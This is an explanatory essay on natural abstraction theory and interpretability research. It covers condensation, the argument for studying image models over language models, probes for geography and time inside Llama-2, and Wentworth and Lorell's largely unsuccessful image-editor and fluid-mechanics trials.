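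Perfect condensation isn't always possible. Take two independent coin tosses and a third bit that records whether they match. Each bit has an entropy of 1, each pair has 2, and all three together have 2. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the private notebooks must be empty. If we add up the sizes of the notebooks needed to answer each of the three single questions, a notebook shared by two bits counts twice and one shared by all three counts three times. This sum must be 3 bits, while all the notebooks together must hold 2. The only solution gives the notebook shared by all three a size of −1 bit, which is impossible.

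Condensation also needs someone to choose the givens, so the criticism about parts applies to it too. Demski notes that Eisenstat avoids calling them "observables" partly because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. Demski prefers to think of the givens as questions someone cares about. He also points out that the theory counts only the effort of fetching information, not the effort of computing with it.

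The theory may not fit images. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) considers a weaker condition under which a learner can recover each latent from any sufficiently large group of the givens it affects. Eisenstat's worked example uses bags of biased dice, and he would like less artificial examples. He doubts that the colours at different points of a visual scene will satisfy this condition, even if it is adjusted for how the points are spread out. One difficulty is that real scenes have detail at every scale. Recovering the overall shape of a tree requires points from most of it, including the branches, but the theory works best when the tree can be recovered without any information about a particular branch.

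Eisenstat suggests that a looser form of agreement may still be possible. He considers a random walk, in which a marker moves one step left or right at a time. One description records where the marker is halfway through, then at the quarter points, and so on. Another records its position at other times. The variables in the two descriptions don't match one to one, but a few variables from one should nearly determine each variable in the other. If images work the same way, two learners could translate between their descriptions of a tree even if they list different parts.

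The paper gives no algorithm for finding a good arrangement, so Kirchner used the score to compare existing methods for extracting concepts from small language models, including GPT-2 small. One was the sparse autoencoder, which finds features that are rarely active, and another was principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. On artificial data with seven hidden yes-or-no concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the ideal score. It also scored best on the openings of children's stories. But when the hidden concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier, principal component analysis scored best, because the sparse autoencoder used its few concepts on single words.

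On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner attributes this to using word positions as the givens, since the fifth word of one passage has no special relation to the fifth word of another. The same is true of fixed pixels in unrelated photographs. He also stresses that he didn't test the main theorem, which would require checking whether two good arrangements contain the same concepts. His results show that the score is usable, at least for short texts, but they are not evidence that learners converge.

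### Building a hierarchy from particle histories

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes to build a world model directly instead of extracting concepts from a trained network. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, the input is a set of complete low-level histories of universes that abstract well. Each history could record, for example, the position of every particle at every moment. The output is the shortest description of each history, organised as a hierarchy of abstractions. For the box of gas, the description might begin with a few quantities like energy and volume and then list the microscopic details they leave out.

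This would answer the question about uniqueness by preferring short descriptions, as the drinkers in the bar did, but finding the shortest description is as impractical as it was for them. Even choosing which variables to examine together is hard, because a system with only 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible groups of them. Ruthenis wants rules of thumb for assembling the data from which to learn each abstraction. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, he compares these rules to a scientist's sense of which features of a new field deserve attention, and admits that his thinking about them is not yet a proper model.

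Ruthenis sketches ways to tackle the subproblems and offers $5 to $100 to readers who find flaws in them. One commenter objected that the plan seems to need a revolution in program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data. That objection seems right unless the rules of thumb are very good. The plan also takes particle histories as input, and these contain far more information than any camera provides. A photograph records light from surfaces at one moment, so a method that worked on particle histories would still need a way to infer the hidden particles or do without them.

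### What the theory still lacks

In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents specify which information a high-level description should contain but leave open much of how to represent it. Wentworth had agreed with Chan, Lang and Jenner about this gap in 2023 and said it had been his main focus for the past month. To address the gap, Wentworth and Lorell ask why so many technical diagrams have the same format. Circuit diagrams and dependency graphs, for example, are both *string diagrams*, in which lines connect boxes. They want to know whether every natural high-level description can take this form and, if so, whether they can prove it.

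A commenter suggested that the format of string diagrams reflects the limits of human minds. Methanol freezes at −98°C, and nobody can explain intuitively why it isn't −96°C. A computer simulation of the molecules gives the right answer, but a diagram of everything that contributes would have too many arrows to follow, so nobody draws one. Another commenter thought that rules of thumb might at least explain why the freezing point isn't −108°C. If the first commenter is right, people see string diagrams everywhere because they only draw them for things that fit the format, and a different mind might use another format.

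The theory also doesn't supply the laws that relate high-level variables. Current and voltage are the important variables for both a resistor and a diode. In an ideal resistor, current is proportional to voltage, while in a diode it rises roughly exponentially with voltage. A method that identified current and voltage as the right variables would not distinguish these two laws. Wentworth and Lorell want general rules for what such laws look like, an efficient way to work them out from low-level behaviour, and a format that can express all of them.

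The last gap is in getting from a summary back to the details. Someone who knows that a photograph shows a brown dog under a tree should be able to produce a realistic patch of its fur. The natural latent contains the information the patch shares with distant parts of the picture, but the patch must also match the pixels around it. A program therefore needs a realistic boundary before it can draw the patch, and the boundary pixels must match their own neighbours in turn. Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to sample such a boundary efficiently. Trained image generators do something close to this in practice, but the theory doesn't yet explain how.

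## The argument for starting from pixels rather than text

Image generators can already draw a patch of fur that fits its surroundings, so one way to find out what the theory lacks is to look inside them. Most interpretability researchers study language models instead. At the end of 2024, Wentworth called that focus a mistake and argued that they should mostly study image models, as he and Lorell do. His case, which he made in a short passage and a series of replies to commenters, comes to four premises:

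1. What matters in the end is patterns in the physical world.
2. Nobody can understand a network's representations without an account of the patterns they represent.
3. Patterns in pixels relate to physical patterns more simply than patterns in tokens do.
4. Text is already made of abstractions, so a researcher who starts there skips the step that needs explaining.

These premises make a good case that image models suit the study of how concepts arise from raw data. The broader conclusion, that the whole field is looking at the wrong models, needs much more support.

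### Dogs and the word "dog"

A statistical relationship between the words "human" and "dog" inside a language model is a fact about text. Wentworth argues that what it tells us about physical humans and dogs is a complicated question. If an image generator learned from photographs, a relationship between the human parts and the dog parts of its pictures is much closer to a fact about people and dogs, such as where a dog tends to be when its owner is in view.

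Text often leaves out what people take for granted. Nearly every dog has four legs, so people rarely mention it, but they tend to mention it when a dog has three. Someone who learned about dogs by counting phrases would therefore overestimate the number of three-legged ones. Photographs are a biased sample too, because people take more pictures of dogs posing than of dogs asleep under a car, but they still show an ordinary dog's legs without anyone having to think of mentioning them.

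One commenter asked why anyone should care more about the physical relationship than the verbal one. The commenter argued that internet text and photographs are both closely tied to the structure of the universe, so networks trained on either should learn the right sort of high-level structure, and that only a completely invented domain would be risky. Wentworth answered that he cares about "whether AI kills all the physical humans", not about whether something somewhere writes a sentence saying so.

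That is hard to dispute as a statement of final aims. But the commenter was denying that research has to deal with physical things from the start to be useful for those aims.

### Studying a network before its surroundings

Wentworth and Lorell want to know which patterns in the environment a network picks up, and are not much interested in its internals for their own sake. Wentworth thinks hardly anyone can say anything useful about a network's representations without a decent description of the kinds of patterns there are to represent. His example is sparse autoencoders, which look for sparse features. Sparsity is common in the world, since most kinds of object are absent from any given scene. But he doubts that sparse features come close to covering all the patterns there are, and a researcher who looks only for them will miss the others or split them into pieces.

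The same commenter replied that many good questions about networks don't depend on what the networks are trained on. Examples include when networks divide into modules, how they correct errors in their own internal signals, and whether the complexity of a network made of several independent circuits is the sum of the circuits' complexities. The answers are presumably much the same for a network trained on photographs as for one trained on web pages. On this view, interpretability researchers are nowhere near ready to ask whether an AI system will kill anyone, so it makes no sense to choose a domain on that basis.

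Wentworth agreed with this description of the field and said it was the problem. In his view, researchers ask about things inside the network, but the important questions are about the things in the environment that the network represents. He thought the gap between the two seemed so large because of the focus on language models, and he expected it to be much easier to close with image models. He thought the work left after that would be closer to ordinary science.

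The commenter seems right that some laws of learning need no account of the environment. Wentworth and Lorell's own mind-first approach studies how networks represent structure before anyone knows what the structure is, which would be impossible if the second premise were strictly true. But in the 2025 update to *The Plan*, they still say that most interpretability work has little bearing on it.

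A weaker version of the premise still holds, which is that when researchers find something recognisable inside a network, they usually had a description of it beforehand. For example, it would be very hard to find a map of the world in a language model without an atlas to compare it with.

### A camera obeys one formula

The claim that pixels are closer to the world than tokens drew the most resistance. One commenter called images a mess because a photograph is a grid of coloured dots that shows a three-dimensional scene through a lens from one angle, whereas text is clean and corresponds naturally to concepts that people understand. Another replied that the path from the scene to the dots is still less messy than the path from the scene to the words.

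The geometry of a simple camera fits in one line. If an object of height H stands at distance Z, its height in the picture is

h = f · H / Z

where f is the focal length measured in pixels. With f = 4,000, a dog 0.6 metres tall at a distance of 3 metres is 800 pixels high, and at 6 metres it is 400 pixels high. A person 1.8 metres tall standing 9 metres away is also 800 pixels high, so the height in one picture doesn't determine the real size. Other things get lost or mixed up as well. Objects hide one another, and a photograph of a painted rock combines the paint with the light.

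The way light from an object forms an image follows optical laws that are the same for dogs, rocks and things nobody has named. No such law connects a dog to the word "dog". A person who sees a dog usually says nothing, but may say "dog", "spaniel", "Rex" or "look out", depending on their language and what they want.

Wentworth's premise concerns how simply the data depend on the world, whereas the commenter was thinking of how easy the data are to reason with. For someone who already has the concept of a chair, "That is a chair" is far easier to reason with than a set of pixels that match a chair from a certain angle in certain light.

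The argument from simple physical laws applies equally to samples from a microphone, since nothing in the four premises favours light over sound. Another commenter asked about audio, and speech-to-text in particular. Speech is a poor choice because recordings differ mostly in their words, and a speech-to-text network also learns from transcripts. Recordings of a busy street would avoid these problems, but they would contain little information about objects that are mostly silent, such as trees and chairs. Physical simulations are more direct than any sensor data because they contain the state of every part. Wentworth and Lorell had spent several weeks trying to apply natural latents to fluid mechanics, without notable results.

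### The work that text has already done

The defender of text added that text already has a lot of useful preprocessing applied to it. Wentworth replied that this preprocessing is one of the main things researchers need to understand, perhaps the main one. A theory of how a grid of numbers becomes "chair" can't start from text, because whoever wrote the text has already done that step.

Another commenter made a similar point from introspection. They had many concepts about the physical world but few about text itself, beyond features such as its tone and language. Their simplest and most robust physical concepts are nouns, which a language model often receives as ready-made tokens, so interpretability researchers have little left to discover about where those concepts came from.

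This is the strongest of the four premises, but it doesn't mean that language models form no concepts of their own. Someone in a separate discussion of image models expected language models to use many useful, systematic features that humans have no name for. Researchers rarely look for these. They pick a familiar idea, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and search for the circuit that handles it. This is harder with images, because most people recognise far more structure in an image than they can put into words. Studying images might therefore train researchers to find unfamiliar concepts, a benefit that isn't among Wentworth's premises.

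Image datasets also contain human sorting. Classifiers learn from human-made lists of labels. One such network, which had only 1,000 labels to choose from, labelled a picture of children playing with a lion as "abaya", a type of loose robe. Many image generators learn from captions. Photographers also usually point the camera at something with a name. The argument for starting from pixels is therefore stronger for image models trained without labels or captions, and it would be stronger still for video from a camera that nobody aims.

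### A map of the world inside Llama-2

If text recorded physical facts only in a form too tangled to learn from, language models would contain little trace of them. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested this by trying to extract a map from Llama-2, a family of language models released that year. They assembled six lists of names with known positions or dates, including 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000.

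They fed each name to the model and recorded its internal numbers at the name's last token, of which there are 4,096 per layer in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. Then they fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts latitude, longitude or date from a weighted sum of those numbers. If A is the table of internal numbers for all the names and Y holds the true values, the weights W are the ones that minimise

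‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark tested each probe on names it had not been fitted to. The scores below are R² values, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

| Names | Quantity predicted | Smallest Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | Largest (70 billion) |
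|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Position | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | Position | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | Position | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

More flexible probes did hardly any better than linear ones, so the information is encoded roughly linearly. Some of it showed up in single neurons. The activity of one neuron in the smallest model correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

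Gurnee and Tegmark considered whether the map might come from the probe's training labels rather than the model. The model might only register which country a place is in, with one feature for France, another for Japan and so on, and the probe could add up these features, weighting each by the country's latitude. To check, they withheld whole countries while fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give 50%. For the largest model, the share was 7% normally and 16% for withheld countries. The probe tended to place a withheld country in the correct direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model itself represents geography and that the probe only memorises how to convert it into degrees.

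### Finding longitude from spelling

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to this reading. It repeats the same test on the same names, using static word vectors instead of a language model. This older technique gives each word one fixed list of 300 numbers, computed from which other words appear near it. The vector for a place is the average of the vectors for the words in its name.

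These averages predicted positions with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with 0.42 to 0.57. They are at a disadvantage partly because they can't distinguish places with the same name, such as Paris in France and Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors that belong to individual Wikipedia articles. Their R² for position was 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for the smallest Llama-2 on the same places. For years of death, theirs was 0.80 and Llama-2's was 0.82, a difference too small to be meaningful. The comparison somewhat favors the article vectors, because each is already tied to the right place or person and they come from Wikipedia, as does the list of places. Llama-2 was still much more precise about places, with half its predictions within 758 km of the right spot, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

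Most of Llama-2's advantage over the averaged word vectors came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. For places, always guessing the average position of the correct country would be enough to reach an R² of 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones, though this was higher than the 0.06 for one standard set of word vectors. When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position.

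One of Barenholtz's results is more favourable to Llama-2. Barenholtz removed everything in the model's internal numbers that a place's country could predict, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. Within countries, the new probe's predictions correlated with actual latitude and longitude at about 0.55 and 0.53. So the model contains some finer geography, but a probe fitted to the whole world mostly doesn't use it because country is easier to use for predicting location.

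Barenholtz's results were part of an argument about whether language models have world models, but they are equally relevant to whether pixels are closer to the world than tokens. They show that physical facts leave strong but indirect traces in text, even before a large network processes it. Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble the names of places further east or west. The eastern words included British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred", while the western ones included "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". A researcher who found a direction for longitude in such data would have found a mixture of spelling conventions and American universities. They would need to know some of the history of the British Empire to connect that mixture to the physical position of Delhi.

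The country result also fits Wentworth's complaint about text. People drew the borders between countries, and the most useful information in text about a place's latitude is which country it is in.

Llama-2 and the other language model Barenholtz tested are small and old by current standards. Accuracy rose with model size in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments, so a much larger model might beat the static vectors by more. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that the text-embedding models now in use also contain reliable information about time and place, but this result alone doesn't show how much of that information simple word statistics could supply.

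### Why the months form a circle

Some physical facts have a surprisingly simple relationship to text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues studied why language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). They found that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Similarly, how often two places appear together depends roughly on the distance between them.

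A simplified version of their model shows how this produces a circle. Write the time of year as an angle θ, and suppose that word i is most common at the angle θi:

P(i | θ) = P(i) · [1 + 0.6 cos(θ − θi)]

A word like "ski" peaks in winter and one like "beach" in summer. If the words are independent once the time of year is known, then averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · [1 + 0.18 cos(θi − θj)]

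Two words that peak on the same date appear together 1.18 times as often as chance, while two that peak half a year apart appear together 0.82 times as often. Word vectors are built so that their dot products approximately match this kind of excess. Since

cos(θi − θj) = cos θi cos θj + sin θi sin θj

the vectors that do this most simply are proportional to (cos θi, sin θi), and these are points on a circle. Karkada and colleagues proved the result for more general curves and found the predicted shapes in large language models as well as in simple word vectors.

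When they also deleted every count of two months appearing together from their Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a common verb. Pixels don't have this kind of ambiguity.) The circle remained because thousands of other words vary with the seasons. "December" still appears near "ski", and "ski" near "January". Adding a handful of very seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

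In natural abstraction terms, the time of year mediates between the words in this model. A single word is weak evidence of the season, but if you cut a long passage about a winter holiday in half, you could infer the season from either half. The season would then be close to a natural latent over the two halves. This is the best evidence that studying text could inform natural abstraction theory, because the season is a latent variable that exists in the physical world and leaves redundant traces throughout a body of writing.

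The connection still has gaps. Because the counts depend only on the distance between two dates, they don't show whether February comes before or after January. A mirror image of a map would also fit the counts for places equally well. Word order or a few labelled examples can settle the direction. The season a month refers to also depends on where the writer lives, since December is in summer in Sydney.

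Other researchers have looked for more detailed structure. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted curves instead of straight lines to the smallest Llama-2 model's representations of release dates and American places. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's representations of spatial relations combine consistently. However, the experiments covered only a few relations and did not test motion or whether objects persist when out of sight. A theory of physical objects must cover both motion and persistence, because the teacup's shape was a natural latent only across snapshots of it at different times.

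Whether pixels relate to the world more simply than tokens depends on the pattern. They do for the shape of a cup or the texture of fur. But text is the more direct source for facts that no ordinary photograph shows, such as when Dante died or that one city is 800 km north of another.

### From one project to the whole field

Only part of the argument is needed for the narrow conclusion that image models suit the study of how concepts arise from raw data. That part says that pixels have a simpler relationship than tokens to visible things like dogs and chairs, and that text already contains the concepts whose origin is in question. Both claims seem true. A researcher could accept them without caring about physical patterns in general, and while believing that much about networks can be understood without a theory of their environment. The commenter who argued longest with Wentworth agreed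 that language models look less suitable for this purpose.

Concluding that the field's focus on language models is a mistake would require strong forms of all four premises. It would have to be true that physical patterns matter for the whole field's immediate work and that little of that work can succeed without an account of them. Pixels would also have to be a better guide than text to most of the patterns that matter for safety, including those, such as deception and ownership, that no camera records directly.

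Even then, the findings from image models would have to apply to language models too, which is more likely if vision and language models represent things in similar ways. If the laws of representation differ between images and text, studying images won't reveal how language models work, but if they are the same, researchers could look for them in language models directly. Wentworth could answer that the laws are the same but easier to find in images.

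One reason to start from pixels is that an impressive image generator is usually much smaller than a comparably impressive language model, so it has fewer parts to understand. Another is that researchers can give some image networks tasks with a known right answer. They can build a scene in 3D software, train a network on pictures of it, and check the network's output for any point against the original scene. Nobody knows exactly what probability a language model should give the next word.

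On the other side, a commenter said many interpretability researchers believe that more techniques work, and give clearer results, on larger and more capable language models, presumably because these have more structured representations. One doubter would have bet weakly that larger models are harder to interpret, and another asked for a concrete example of a technique that improves. Llama-2's map may be an example, since the probes became more accurate as the model grew. But the larger model may contain more facts about places, which would raise the probes' accuracy without making the model easier to understand.

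A third view was that interpretability works best on models of intermediate capability. On this view, models weaker than GPT-2 are too primitive for human intuitions to be much use, while in very large ones the number of possible features grows so fast that researchers struggle to keep up. If so, small image networks may be too primitive, and one commenter suggested trying Wentworth and Lorell's ideas on absurdly oversized image models instead. The project may not have the money for that.

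Another commenter compared the choice to designing climbing equipment. If large cliffs are what matter, it makes sense to test the equipment on them, even if nobody reaches the top. Wentworth's answer to this kind of argument is that findings about today's networks may not apply to tomorrow's. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, for example, had begun to produce a long internal conversation before acting. The tokens of such a system relate to its effects on the world very differently from those of a system that just continues a text. Research tied closely to current language models could lose its relevance when that relationship changes.

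That worry applies to image models too, and it also suggests a reason to study language models. If a system acts by writing commands and messages, predicting what it will do to physical humans eventually requires working out how its words connect to the world. Wentworth is right that this is a complicated question. Starting with images may be good preparation, but researchers will still have to answer the question afterwards.

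The broad conclusion is therefore not established. Much of it depends on whether concepts are easier to find in image models, which only trials can show. When Wentworth made the argument, he and Lorell had already spent three or four months on one such trial, an image editor meant to work by changing natural latents inside a generator.

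## The programme's own trials with image models

Before the image editor, Wentworth tried the theory in 2022 on much smaller networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. At the end of that year he reported that he had calculated "local" natural abstractions in an image generator and that this "worked quite well". He hadn't written the experiment up, and he doesn't appear to have done so since. The fullest account is a few paragraphs in reply to a question about an earlier experiment.

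That earlier experiment used a network that classifies digits, and it went badly because a handful of digits that the network misclassified or barely got right dominated all the effects. He then moved to a network that draws digits.

### Small changes to a handwritten digit

A generator turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture, x. Wentworth calculated how much each pixel changes when each of those numbers changes slightly. The results form a table called the Jacobian:

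Jᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ / ∂zⱼ

He then applied a singular value decomposition, the same tool he had used on random networks in *Computing Natural Abstractions*. A large singular value corresponds to a way the picture can easily change, while a value near zero corresponds to a change that no small adjustment of z will produce. The calculation is "local" because it covers only small changes to one picture, such as a slightly more slanted 7, and not the difference between a 7 and a 4.

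Wentworth compared two separately trained generators by finding inputs that made both draw approximately the same digit. The ways that digit could change were roughly the same in both generators. He also compared non-adjacent patches of a picture. A rough version of the theory predicts that such patches depend on the same few combinations of the numbers in z, and otherwise on different ones. He found this prediction "basically correct".

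The table illustrates what he was looking for, using a made-up generator that takes three input numbers and draws a 1. It gives the change in brightness of two pixels near the top and two near the bottom when each input rises by one small unit.

| Pixel | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Top, right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom, left | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom, right | 1 | −1 | 0 |

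Raising z₁ and z₂ together changes both patches, as slanting the stroke would. Raising z₃ changes only the top, perhaps by adding a hook, and raising z₁ while lowering z₂ changes only the bottom. If all three inputs receive small, independent Gaussian changes of equal size, the change in z₁ + z₂ can be determined from either patch, and the patches otherwise change independently. The slant is therefore an exact natural latent for small changes, although no single input represents it.

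The agreement between the two generators is weaker evidence than it seems. If both fit the data well, they must allow roughly the same small changes to a given digit, because real digits vary in those ways, so they would agree even if their internals had nothing in common. A commenter similarly argued that methods like this can't distinguish networks that behave alike but work differently, and Wentworth had already said that the experiment revealed little about network internals.

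The result about patches is more interesting, because a good fit doesn't guarantee it. But a digit is usually one or two strokes of the same pen, so almost any theory would predict that its slant and thickness link distant patches. Wentworth gave no figures for how many combinations the patches shared or how independent they otherwise were. He called the work "rough heuristic testing" and said he had not derived the predictions carefully from the theory.

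### From digits to a person's head

The image editor was supposed to be a real product. Wentworth had long wanted a practical tool, and *The Pragmascope Idea* describes one that would show which "things" are present in a system. He considered the core theory "80% nailed down" even before he had natural latents. By the end of 2023, natural latents had given him a way to handle approximation, which he had seen as the biggest problem with his mathematics. He and Lorell decided that the next step was to build something and learn from users how well the theory worked.

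Wentworth and Lorell planned to find natural latents among the internal numbers of a standard image generator and change them to edit its pictures. Other people had built similar editors, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better, so that users would feel they were directly changing recognisable things in the picture.

They took what they called a "speedrun" approach, trying the easiest and crudest method available at every step. They thought this probably wouldn't be enough, but expected to learn something useful if it failed. After three or four months the editor didn't work very well, and they had learned little. They now consider the project "a pretty major mistake".

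A commenter asked how the editor's results could be reconciled with the earlier success with digits. Wentworth answered that the editor had done about as well as the digit experiment, but that their goal for it had been much higher. With the digits, it was enough to move anything in any natural way, while the editor was supposed to do things like move one person's head.

That explanation makes both the failure and the earlier success less striking, since "worked quite well" and "did not work very well" describe about the same level of performance. It also shows how much harder the new task was. When a head moves, the hair and ears must move with it and the neck must bend, while everyone else in the picture stays still. The network also has to generate the part of the wall that the head was hiding.

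Local calculations are poorly suited to moving a head 50 pixels across a picture. They start from a single picture in which certain patches show the head, so they avoid the problem that objects move from one photograph to the next. But once the head has moved that far, some of those patches show wallpaper instead. A program would have to move the head a little, recalculate everything, and repeat, and small errors could add up.

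### Fluids and a later image project

In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks trying to apply natural latents to fluid mechanics. A fluid simulator divides space into cells and calculates how each affects its neighbours. Halving the cells' width requires eight times as many cells and usually twice as many time steps, which is about 16 times the work. Engineers therefore use fairly large cells and write separate formulas for swirls too small for the cells to capture. Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would identify which information about each region matters to distant parts of the fluid, so that nobody would have to choose it by hand. An ideal version would make existing simulators "completely obsolete", but the work produced nothing notable.

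Fluids seem a better test than the editor in one respect, because a researcher can measure the summary's predictions against a much finer simulation. With the editor, someone has to judge by eye whether the edited photograph looks natural.

At the end of 2024, Wentworth said that he and Lorell were working on another project with an image generator and might write more about it later. They don't appear to have published any results from it. The 2025 update to *The Plan* doesn't mention the project, and describes their main work as an open-ended search for the next piece of theory.

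### Why the editor may have failed

The failure is only weak evidence against the theory, because a rushed editor, built the crudest way throughout, would probably have failed even if the theory were right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone gives the theory even odds and expects such an editor to fail 90% of the time if the theory is right and 99% of the time if it is wrong. The failure should lower their confidence only from 50% to 48%. If a careful attempt would fail just 30% of the time under a correct theory, and still 99% of the time under a wrong one, its failure should lower their confidence to 23%.

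Several things could have gone wrong, and different observations would point to each.

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The theory is wrong about objects like heads | In computer-drawn scenes with known contents, no variable comes close to being a natural latent over patches of a head |
| The approximation is too loose | A variable nearly passes the tests, but edits get worse as the object covers more patches |
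| The method was too crude | A slower, more exact calculation on the same network gives good edits |
| The network stores the pattern differently | The head's position is readable from the network's internal numbers, but changing them in a straight line spoils the picture |

A researcher can test whether the theory is wrong without a neural network, by rendering a million scenes in 3D software, recording where each head is, and measuring how well the patches meet the two conditions. If the patches fall far short of them, a better editor won't help.

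Small approximation errors could together spoil an edit. If a head covers 100 patches and each moves correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole head moves correctly only 37% of the time. People notice a misplaced ear immediately, so a latent that is good enough for prediction may be too inaccurate for image editing.

Neural networks store some patterns as loops, such as the circle of months in language models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives numbers and days of the week as further examples in its article *the world inside neural networks*. January and July are on opposite sides of the circle of months, and the point halfway between them on a straight line is equally far from all twelve months. If an image generator stored the angle of a head on a similar loop, an edit that moved in a straight line between two angles would pass through points that correspond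 to no angle.

Another possible cause is that the theory doesn't specify coordinates for a natural latent. Patches of the same face share its position, size, skin tone and lighting, so an editor could find the right latent and still change the lighting whenever a user dragged the head. The edited pictures would then look realistic but change in several ways at once.

A crude method seems the most likely cause, given how Wentworth and Lorell describe the project, though a better method wouldn't by itself have told them which number represented the head's position. Image networks probably can have usable controls. *Disentangled representations via* (2025) reports finding meaningful directions without labels in a diffusion model, which makes images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. However, that model was trained together with a second network that gives each image an explicit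 representation, whereas Wentworth and Lorell used a standard generator not designed for their purpose.

### The missing tests

In 2023, before work on the editor began, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained about the lack of experiments. Wentworth had announced his project to test the hypothesis almost two years earlier, but there had been no major empirical test, although testing was the original reason for developing the theory. They weren't sure the project was much closer to such a test than when it started, and they thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether different networks learn the same concepts. They also proposed some experiments.

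Wentworth liked the proposals and mentioned his simple checks on digit networks. He replied that he already had a lot of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis. The details remained, and it was hard to tell whether an experiment on them was measuring the right thing. He ran experiments when they helped him find the right answer, not to produce an impressive, defensible proof. He thought academic incentives push researchers to spend too much effort on making their work defensible.

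One reviewer agreed about academia and admitted to having done such work, but also warned of the opposite danger, that people think constantly about important problems and never get a usable, concrete result. Another critic wanted any sign that the theory could identify the abstractions in a real system such as GPT-2.

Wentworth's reply reasonably defends running rough experiments, but not leaving them unpublished. Gillen and Harwood could find the mistake about resampling because Wentworth and Lorell had published the proof. Nobody can check the digit experiment or the editor in the same way without the pictures, measurements or code. An outsider who saw the failed edits might be able to tell whether heads came apart, moved along with the lighting, or didn't move at all.

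The lack of feedback also matters for the programme's schedule. At the end of 2024, Wentworth estimated that he and Lorell needed to become three or four times as productive to be roughly on track. He thought this was much more plausible if they could get regular feedback from experiments, which the editor was supposed to provide.

### Learning how patterns are stored

The mind-first approach most directly addresses the possibility that the network stores the pattern in an unexpected form. For the editor, Wentworth and Lorell had to know that they were looking for natural latents and guess how the network would represent them. Mind-first research would replace that guess with a general law of how networks represent such patterns.

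The 2025 update to *The Plan* lists some mathematical tools for this, including singular learning theory, which studies how many settings of a network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) give nearly the same behaviour. If training ends up in a region with many equivalent settings, counting them may help predict what the network learns. A commenter objected that the standard version of the theory describes a learner that compares all possible settings at once, whereas real training moves through them in small steps, so what a network learns also depends on the path training takes. A solution that is useless until every part is in place, like the secret set of pixels, takes a number of steps exponential in its size to learn. But if a network can learn a solution with 1,000 parts in useful pieces of at most 50, the number of steps is exponential only in 50.

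Another tool is the commutative diagram, which requires two routes to give the same result. For example, summarising a gas and then predicting how the summary will change should give the same answer as simulating every molecule and summarising at the end. In networks, these diagrams have some surprising approximate solutions, including representations in which few units are active at a time.

The update cites the sketch *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* as an example of what a law of how networks store patterns might look like. The sketch describes two electronic components in series. A process like neural network training adjusts both until the pair passes on a digital signal correctly, so that a 0 comes out as 0 and a 1 as 1. Nothing specifies which voltages the first component should use to send the signal to the second. At the input, 0 to 1.2 volts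 might mean 0, and 3.5 to 5 volts might mean 1. Between the components, voltages below 0.5 or above 4.6 could mean 0, and 2.6 to 3.8 volts could mean 1. This strange format would work if both components followed it.

Once the voltage formats are fixed, neither component's parameters restrict the other's. The number of parameter settings that work is therefore a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

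H = H₁(input format, middle format) + H₂(middle format, output format)

According to the sketch, training will end up with formats for which H is close to its maximum. Suppose the strange middle format works with 2,000 settings of the first component but only 10 of the second, while a plain format works with 1,000 and 500. The strange format then allows 20,000 working combinations, and the plain one allows 500,000. If training were equally likely to reach any working combination, it would end up with the plain format 25 times as often.

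A format that swaps high and low voltages in the middle might work equally well, since two components that each reverse a signal also pass it on correctly. Counting settings wouldn't favour either version, but both carry the same information under different labels, and the theorems about natural latents guarantee no more agreement than that. In an image generator, the equivalent of the middle voltage would be the information one part of the network passes to another about the position of a head. Researchers could use a law that predicted the format of this information to work out where and how to make an edit.

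The same commenter doubted that this kind of counting would work for real networks, because they rarely have parameters to spare. A network can nearly always use extra capacity to predict slightly better or memorise another example, so training constrains the parameters until they have hardly any freedom left. Some freedom always remains, because 500 interchangeable units in one layer, for example, can be arranged in about 10¹¹³⁴ orders without changing what the network does. But this is true whatever the network has learned, so counting these orders doesn't help identify what it learned.

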